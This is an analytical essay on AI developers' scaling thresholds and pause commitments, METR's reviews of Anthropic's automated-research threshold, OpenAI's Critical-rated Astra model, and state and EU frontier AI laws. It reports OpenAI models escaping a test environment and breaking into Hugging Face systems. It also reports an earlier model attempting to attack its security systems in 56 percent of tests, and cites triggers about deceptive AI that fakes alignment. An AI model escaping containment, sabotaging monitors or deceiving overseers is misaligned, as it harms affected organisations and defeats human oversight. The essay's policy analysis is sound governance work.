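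Surveys were no easier to interpret under the new threshold. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they could get done with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median answer was four times as much, according to The Deep Dive (2026), though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Even a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed at which AI improves, because that speed also depends on other things, such as computing power. A more productive researcher may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

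Suppose that progress depends equally on research labour and computing power, and grows with the square root of each. Quadrupling the labour would then double the rate of progress, which is exactly the threshold. The same fourfold gain would fall short of the threshold if labour mattered less than computing power, and exceed it if labour mattered more. Nobody knows the actual proportions, so even an accurate survey would not settle whether the threshold had been met.

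Anthropic was releasing models too quickly for outside testers to settle whether they had crossed a threshold. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR added a few tests of its own over ten working days. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then edit before METR approved the final text. Such a review may catch a mistake in Anthropic's reasoning, but Anthropic still controls most of the evidence.

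In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in November: the capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### A threshold met on expectation

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than before, that the pace of progress had not yet doubled, as SiliconANGLE reported. Its remaining measures did not agree well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, compares Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, with Claude Mythos 5. On a combined index of benchmarks, Model 2 was ahead by about a month's worth of progress. On a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent against 50.3 percent, a much larger gap.

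METR then examined the unredacted report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and thought the public report had understated the acceleration.

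Anthropic had written publicly that leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but it would also have been accurate for a factor of 1.2, so readers had no way of knowing that the company was within 2 percent of the factor of 2 in its own policy.

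The policy sets two conditions besides passing 2. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, though it believed its models had since become a key reason the faster pace continued. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

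Anthropic's August verdict was therefore a reasonable best guess. But its 2024 policy had required more, and nobody could have argued that 1.97 was "sufficiently far away" from 2. The same doubt that would have counted as a crossing under that policy left the company below the threshold in August.

The evidence in METR's broader assessment was no more decisive. The assessment covered about eleven weeks of data and interviews up to late October, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the plausible range ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, so the threshold was close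 to the middle. METR added that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not speaking for it, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People who follow the subject closely had started from very different estimates, and no public test could reconcile them.

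Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling.

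Benchmarks measure models after the research that produced them is finished, so a company that waits for them to show a doubling will find out late. In the first version of its prospectus, on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Because expectations count, Anthropic could rely on a forecast to treat the threshold as met without settling whether 1.97 was really 2.

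Anthropic made this decision against its apparent interest shortly before going public, which is a reason to take the decision seriously. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and its forecasts for future models were among the evidence that METR could not publish. This makes it almost impossible for outsiders to check whether the forecast was too high, or whether Anthropic should have made it in August.

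## Whether crossing a threshold has led developers to stop

Many people who worried about AI accepted if-then commitments as a compromise. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, they tolerated scaling below the threshold because they understood that a developer would have to pause if it crossed the threshold and could not meet its own conditions. Critics say that if developers do not stop after crossing it, the compromise has only given them permission to scale.

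### A pause or a checklist

In 2023, readers of Anthropic's first policy disagreed about whether it contained a pause at all. One critic listed what the company would have to do before it scaled beyond a model that triggered its ASL-3 tests:

- secure the weights well enough that ordinary criminals would be unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense;
- be ready to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute;
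- publish a description of the next level, ASL-4, and its plans for models that reached it.

Oliver Habryka could not imagine Anthropic wanting to scale and being unable to, because it could complete its security checklist and proceed. The critic agreed and thought the checklist's last item was especially weak, because a blog post would satisfy it. A concrete commitment would have named an unsolved problem that Anthropic had to solve and a way to verify the solution.

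A defender replied that a conditional pause is supposed to work this way. The developer has to pause until it meets a standard, so if it meets the standard early it never has to pause, and the prospect of a pause gives it a reason to meet the standard sooner. The defender conceded that the ASL-4 item was a promise Anthropic had yet to fulfill. Evan Hubinger was more impatient with the critics, and pointed to a sentence in bold type that committed Anthropic to pause whenever its scaling got ahead of its safeguards.

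Both sides could claim to have been right about ASL-3. Anthropic had the safeguards ready when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so it met its requirements and continued. But its version history shows that it had weakened those requirements earlier that month by amending a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Previously, the footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Holden Karnofsky later wrote that it would have been unrealistic, in the time available, to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. He may well be right, but a conditional pause cannot do much to hasten a safeguard if the company can drop the requirement for it.

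A prediction market in 2023 gave a 35 percent chance that the security commitments would make Anthropic pause for at least a month. By April 2026, a market Habryka had opened on whether the policy would ever force a pause was at about zero percent, according to Mowshowitz.

### Escape clauses

Anthropic's first policy also included an exception for an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund explain that the company might loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Simeon Campos called this kind of exception a white knight clause. The name fits a developer that races ahead because it sees itself as the rescuer, and few developers are likely to see themselves as reckless.

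In 2024 Anthropic made the exception much broader. The earlier version applied only if a rival was a bad actor on the verge of causing a catastrophe. The new one applied if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

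OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a narrower clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has built or released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this last condition with weak ones.

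Under either clause, a developer's restraint above a threshold depends partly on its least careful competitor. Anthropic never had to invoke its exception because it rewrote the policy first. Karnofsky had considered keeping the old promises until the company needed the exception. He decided against it because he expected that nobody would be alarmed and that other developers would learn they could scrap commitments that became inconvenient enough.

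### What Anthropic removed and what replaced it

With version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. The version still contains thresholds, but with two responses for each, as in these three examples:

| Threshold | Recommended for every frontier developer | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapons | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
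| AI systems with the opportunity for high-stakes sabotage | A strong argument that they will not carry it out | Publish its assessment of their capabilities, its monitoring and the risk |
| Automated research | A strong argument that neither state-backed users nor malicious insiders could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, better red teaming and published reports |

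The middle column is close to an affirmative safety rule. Anthropic suggests that third parties should decide which developers have to make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. It therefore accepts that developers should bear the burden of proof if all of them do, but it will not commit to bearing it alone. The company previously treated protecting the weights from state-backed thieves as its own future obligation, but now only recommends it.

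The Risk Report is one of two kinds of document that partly replace the old promises. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because its rivals would pose that risk anyway, it must say so in the report, compare itself with its competitors, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This reasoning used to be an emergency exception but now has a regular procedure. If it plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

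The other document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic promises to grade itself publicly on these goals but does not promise to delay a model if it misses them.

The difference had a practical effect in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. That threshold came from the higher of the two levels in its previous policy. People at the company had generally understood the old level to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it lacked that protection and could not use its exception. Under the new policy, the declaration called for the measures in the right-hand column, and Anthropic did not have to stop.

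### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky had pushed for these changes for about a year. He wrote that in 2023 he had wanted the policies to make developers work faster on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He thought it possible that a few developers with a large lead would slow down, but for him a substantial voluntary pause was "never a major part of the hope".

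Karnofsky's earlier writing mostly supports him. METR's 2023 template and his own 2024 paper both suggested escape clauses and anticipated regulation. But the 2024 paper also defined an if-then commitment as including delay "if needed", and introduced the escape clause only later in the text. Other people at Anthropic seem to have made stronger claims. Habryka says that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding, and that the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka found Karnofsky's own statements consistent over the years. Karnofsky may therefore never have expected a pause, and many people may have supported the policy because his colleagues had led them to expect one.

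Another of his reasons was that the old rule put pressure on judgements about thresholds. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher levels could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he saw little public benefit in the pause that would follow. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he had felt the pressure and expected it to grow.

The November declaration gives this argument some support. Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold while preparing to sell shares to the public, and it would have had a much stronger motive to avoid the announcement if a pause had come with it. But encouraging candid measurement in this way meant weakening the consequences of crossing the threshold. Anthropic could instead have addressed the conflict of interest by keeping the pause and letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed.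 Karnofsky would still have objected, because he thought it was usually a bad idea in itself for one developer to pause alone.

He expected some companies close behind the leaders to treat a pause as an opportunity to catch up. (An Anthropic executive similarly asked why the company should bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.) He also doubted that a pause would persuade governments, because the evidence was likely to remain in the grey zone. He could imagine a unilateral pause someday being the best way to raise the alarm, but he did not want to promise one in advance. He did not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one.

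### Reactions to the rewrite

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but he still thought that it had broken them and that people had relied on them. He wrote that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He also noted that the 2024 exception covered cases where a rival reached a threshold first and Anthropic would add little to the danger, while the rewritten policy allowed Anthropic to cross first even if it added a great deal. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost.

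Few critics wanted Anthropic to follow its old policy simply because it had published it. Habryka thought that the policy had been unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Hubinger maintained that he had said only that the policy made its lines clear, not that the lines would never move. Habryka replied that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. This objection is more basic than the one about the checklist, because even demanding conditions cannot bind a company that can rewrite them.

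Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI but wrote for themselves, began with a negative view of the rewrite and ended with a more favourable one. They saw three options for a company that could not meet its own standard:

- pause and fall behind;
- use the exception, and be tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small;
- drop the promise and explain why.

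They preferred the third. They valued the new reports, particularly because these can cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits such risks and justifies the release anyway would cause less alarm than a broken promise to pause. They worried less about this than other people did, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

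They also thought the company could have promised more without depending on its rivals. For example, it could have guaranteed a minimum level of staff or spending for the Roadmap, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Competition explains why a company might refuse to stop alone, but it is a poor reason to refuse these smaller commitments.

Anthropic also lost some trust over the rewrite. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had made its promise to pause look more binding than it was, and they thought that rebuilding trust would depend on whether it followed its new policy. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was disappointed for the second time. He recalled Anthropic employees saying in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. By his account, Anthropic later abandoned that idea and the policy became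 the reason to trust the company, until Anthropic backed away from the policy too.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI kept a stricter rule than Anthropic's for the top of its scale. Its 2025 framework defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected, real-world systems. A model also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets. Under the framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

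The word "specified" weakens this rule, because a company can specify a safeguard much faster than it can show that the safeguard works. Elsewhere, the framework does require safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. But OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls even the lower standard, High, "super vague" and finds it unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI had set a threshold for stopping without yet defining what would allow it to continue, as Anthropic had done with ASL-4 in 2023.

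In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Afterward, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, then restored it in stages. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical. Astra had no part in the break-in. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

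Development slowed but did not stop. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security controls, but other work continued. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks were still on hold. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied smaller ones. That run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI then released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra, which the company's *Safety overview* described as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

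Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the rule. The rule required a halt for a model that had reached Critical, and in August OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra had. By the time it confirmed the rating, it believed it had adequate safeguards. Anyone who took "halt" to mean that work on a possibly Critical model would stop has reason to complain, since some of that work continued throughout. But OpenAI did pause some work while it was still unsure whether Astra was Critical. Critics had predicted that developers would carry on as usual until somebody proved danger, and in this case they were wrong.

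It is hard to say how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. A company with no framework might also have stopped training for two weeks after its models broke into another company's systems. The restrictions on Astra followed more directly from the rating, though OpenAI's staff may also have influenced them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

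OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new safeguards took roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitored. If the monitors flagged a serious violation, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of tests, so readers could not calculate how often Astra might still attempt such attacks.

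OpenAI itself decided that these safeguards were enough. The 2023 dispute therefore remains largely unresolved, because a company again stopped some work, completed its own list of safeguards and continued. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed this, arguing that pacing AI development means developers giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and need not mean a fixed delay. Freedman expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. OpenAI restarted its largest run three weeks after it first warned that Astra might be Critical. Karnofsky's forecast that no company would slow down significantly on its own still holds if three weeks is too short to count as significant.

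### Safeguards that thresholds produced

Thresholds have changed what developers build, even if they have rarely stopped anyone. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, without something like its policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons largely because the policy required strong protection.

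Teams beyond those that invented the classifiers had to build them into products, keep them running at low cost and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Someone had to decide which customers could have exemptions, and partners that sold access to the models had to run the same protections. Many of the people involved had other priorities, but because Anthropic had publicly declared its goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer could press all of them to cooperate. Karnofsky was still unsure whether the result justified the effort.

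Anthropic also wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it thought it met the ASL-3 standard. Afterwards, when someone proposed weakening a protection, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. The need to explain changes made staff more reluctant to increase the risk, though it didn't forbid any particular change.

The policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led Anthropic to build up its security work, but the company concentrated on protecting the weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worried that Anthropic had neglected many duller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

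He helped run the policy, so he knows what happened inside Anthropic but also has a reason to believe the work was worthwhile. His account is more credible because it includes failures. Still, nobody can know how the company would have behaved without a policy. OpenAI introduced similar protections against biological misuse in 2025 under its own thresholds. This could mean that thresholds work, or that both companies would have responded to the same danger without them.

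The urgency disappeared when Anthropic turned to ASL-4. Karnofsky describes a choice between desperate projects that would probably fail and gradual improvements made while hoping that the requirements would not apply soon. He concluded that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. This suggests that thresholds are better at getting a company to build safeguards it can finish in time than at making it wait for safeguards it can't. Anthropic strengthened its protections at ASL-3, where it could comply and keep scaling. For the higher levels, where it expected compliance to mean stopping or nearly stopping, it changed the policy before reaching that point.

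The Roadmap tests whether a company will pursue such targets without the threat of a pause. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty program combined. The company had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027. It announced that it had finished in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Another goal, which it completed in April, was to launch some ambitious research projects, which is much easier than succeeding at them. Anthropic chose these goals and decided when it had met them.

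### Triggers from 2020

In 2025 Michael Dickens proposed judging developers by the commitments people might have written several years earlier. He suggested that someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI appeared deceptive or misaligned, or pretended to be aligned. AI models had since done, or nearly done, everything on his list. Dickens concluded that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agreed on the right safeguards, and then fully implement them. He admitted in a footnote that one result had technically fallen short of his trigger, but he thought this mattered little because developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it is definitely dangerous.

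His argument implies that a company that revises a threshold whenever models get close may never cross one, however capable its models become. Comparing a model with the current thresholds can miss this.

But Dickens wrote his list in 2025, when he already knew what AI had done. The list would be better evidence if people had published these triggers in 2020, along with others that models have not reached. Some early triggers may also have been mistaken. An AI that deceives a researcher in an artificial test has behaved worryingly, but it may be too weak to do serious harm, and researchers could judge this better in 2025 than in 2020.

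In 2023, Anthropic treated early signs of autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards. In 2024, it turned this trigger into a checkpoint, which would lead to more testing and faster preparation but would no longer automatically require the stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained in its list of changes that it no longer believed replication at the original level called for ASL-3 protection. This may have been a sound correction, but anyone who had accepted scaling below the original threshold because Anthropic promised ASL-3 safeguards above it could no longer rely on that promise a year later.

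## Whether company thresholds have weakened or prepared the way for law

In 2023, both critics and defenders of RSPs expected governments to copy them. Akash Wasil feared that the copies would "lock-in an incorrect burden of proof". He imagined a rule that let a company keep scaling until auditors showed clear signs of danger and proved its safeguards insufficient. He considered this the opposite of what people expect in other high-risk industries. He accepted that governments find it easier to require something companies already do, so he wanted METR to say publicly that developers should have to give affirmative evidence of safety, and that it would strongly support laws demanding more than an absence of dangerous capabilities.

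Holden Karnofsky was more hopeful. He expected lawmakers to treat the companies' own standards as a minimum if there was political support for going well beyond what companies wanted. Without that support, he thought conditional pauses in industry standards would still be a major benefit. Paul Christiano wanted stricter rules than developers were likely to volunteer, and he also expected RSPs to help bring them about.

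Karnofsky allowed for weak political support, so weak laws would not refute his prediction. They would support Wasil's only if company policies had helped weaken them. Both predictions can now be compared with the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, and with the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois enacted over the following year.

### State laws built on company frameworks

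California's legislature cited company policies to explain why it was passing SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks a best practice, but not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. The bill that became New York's final RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) gives its reason in almost the same words. Both predictions were therefore right that lawmakers would start from company practice.

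SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they apply safeguards when a model has those capabilities. The developers choose both the thresholds and the safeguards.

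The law does not require a developer to show anything about a model's safety before training it. By the time it releases the model, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risk from internal use of its models. But it doesn't have to show that the risk is low, and no official has to approve the report. If a developer's framework allowed it, the developer could report a substantial risk of catastrophe and release the model the same day without breaking this part of the law.

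The law bases its reporting requirement on computing power, so even a model below the developer's own thresholds needs a report. This is more than a bare if-then commitment requires, but the developer only has to disclose information, not persuade anyone. Smaller companies with frontier models need to report only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and their reports need not assess catastrophic risk.

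The ban on false statements may matter more than it seems. A developer must not make materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company sees no successes in 300 trials and announces on that basis that its model is below a threshold of one success per thousand attempts. That is too few trials to support the claim, so the company might be breaking the law. It could instead say that the tests were inconclusive, and the law would still let it release the model.

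SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of certain kinds of harm. In 2023, Joe Collman worried mainly about dangers that nobody had foreseen, and a developer has no duty to report on those.

New York's law makes company promises enforceable. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the law's revenue limit, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. But a company can remove a promise from its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could use this process to remove a promise to pause like the one Anthropic dropped in version 3.0 of its policy. The penalties also give companies a reason to make fewer promises.

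### The ban that New York dropped

New York's legislature had originally passed a stronger bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model when the release posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from specified causes such as a biological weapon. The ban would have applied regardless of the thresholds a developer had chosen. Developers would also have had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could have sought a court order to stop a violation.

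Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, no longer contains the ban, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Hochul had objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

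Even the original ban would not have required developers to prove safety. The attorney general would have had to sue, and the side that sues ordinarily has to prove its case. But the state would have had to prove only that the risk was unreasonable, not that the model would cause a disaster or even that it probably could. A court might have found a 5 percent chance of mass death unreasonable.

The final law does set one condition that applies before training. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. To meet this condition, the developer only has to give its name, addresses, major owners and contacts, and pay its share of the cost of running the office that administers the law; it doesn't have to provide any information about the model.

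California's legislature had also passed a ban of this kind, in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Lawmakers weakened its successor, SB 53, before passing it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, among other changes made to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue cutoff for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

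Illinois then required audits in its own law. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the first state to do so, and the three state laws as otherwise very similar. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with only limited redactions.

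Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work. But the auditor only has to check whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework, not whether its models are safe. A developer can therefore pass the audit by following a framework that sets a threshold far too high or lets it proceed after inconclusive tests.

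Illinois is still the best American evidence for Karnofsky's prediction, because its lawmakers took a law based on company practice and added a requirement that companies had not generally accepted. New York is evidence for the opposite view, because its legislature passed stricter rules and then cut them back to resemble California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. If Congress or another state adopts that standard unchanged, it will mostly be enacting rules that companies had already applied to themselves.

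### What Europe requires before a risk counts as acceptable

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act doesn't make clear what this means in practice. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides the details. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must meet the Act's requirements in another way.

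The EU code borrows heavily from company policies, but it changes what a developer has to do with a safety framework. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk, treats the frameworks the code requires as the same kind of document as RSPs and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must identify the systemic risks it poses, analyse each of them and determine whether they are acceptable. Every developer must consider four kinds of risk:

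- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Under the code, a signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again if the risks are "not determined to be acceptable". This wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must find the risks acceptable before proceeding. A rule that applied only to risks found to be unacceptable would let a company proceed after an inconclusive assessment. The text of Commitment 4, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, applies the same test to decisions about whether to continue developing or using a model. During development, though, signatories can mostly rely on lighter tests, which they run at points they choose and have to justify.

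The developer also writes the criteria for what is acceptable. These normally divide each risk into tiers based on what a model can do, much like the thresholds in company policies. The developer must justify the tiers, describe the safeguards each would need, and leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. A model below a tier may therefore count as acceptable, but only if the company has explained in writing why that tier is in the right place. This is similar to the affirmative case that Anthropic required of itself in 2024, except that European officials can read the framework without redactions and it must cover more kinds of risk.

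In the code's introduction, signatories also recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data does not yet allow a complete assessment. They accept that they will often need to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Under the state laws, by contrast, a developer's own framework determines how much uncertainty it may tolerate.

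The European rule still falls short of *Affirmative safety*, which would have a regulator set numerical ceilings and decide whether a developer had met them. The code sets no ceiling, and although the developer has to show that its model is acceptable, it makes the first judgement itself. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require further safeguards only if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

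The people who led the drafting also worried that the rules would cover too many models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to consider raising it or making it easier for developers to argue that their models pose no systemic risk. They thought the duties should apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

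| Law or code | Before training | Before or at release | If a model is below the developer's own thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer shows nothing about the model | It publishes its risk assessments and their results | It still has to publish them |
| New York, RAISE Act | It files its name, owners and contacts | It publishes its risk assessments and their results | It still has to publish them |
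| Illinois, SB 315 | It files a disclosure statement | It publishes its risk assessments and their results | It still has to publish them, and undergo yearly audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | It plans tests to run during development | It determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, and reports to the AI Office | It still has to assess the model fully and justify its criteria |

Wasil's fear was largely justified in the three states, and he was too optimistic in one way. He imagined a rule that let auditors stop a company by proving danger, but an auditor in Illinois has no such power, and neither California nor New York lets an official block a release because a model is too dangerous. The European code also grew out of company frameworks, yet its default is close to the one Wasil wanted. Lawmakers who start from if-then commitments can therefore still require developers to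 show that risks are acceptable.

### Whether lawmakers would have accepted more

In 2026 Karnofsky concluded that he and his colleagues had overestimated policymakers' willingness to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. He thought the most promising laws consisted in substantial part of a requirement to have something like an RSP. But no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under particular conditions.

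He explained that officials, in his experience, care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without unduly slowing the industry, so they find it much easier to require what developers already do. He thought this could change, and he wanted company policies to keep recommending stricter rules for everyone. But as long as it holds, weak company policies will tend to produce weak laws, which is closer to Wasil's prediction than to Karnofsky's original hope.

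Karnofsky also considered how officials might respond when a company recommends strict standards for the industry without promising to meet them if its competitors do not. They might dismiss the recommendations as empty talk, or they might realise that they cannot leave the problem to companies. He thought both conclusions would be mostly true.

In an online exchange about what to learn from RSPs, a critic argued that there had been more appetite for regulating AI directly than for regulation that would apply only once AI had a dangerous capability. The critic pointed to SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some harms, and to proposals by Senator Bernie Sanders and others for a moratorium on building data centres. Either could slow AI development immediately. The critic had not heard of any convincing proposal for using a capability test to trigger government action, and thought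 advocates should have spent more time talking to policymakers directly about the risk of extinction.

A defender of RSPs replied that proposals to slow AI deliberately had made no progress. Governments had used computing thresholds to decide who must report, but the defender had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs. By contrast, SB 53 and the European code both contained significant elements of RSPs. The defender also objected that the critic was comparing one narrow idea with a range of measures, from chip taxes to nationalisation.

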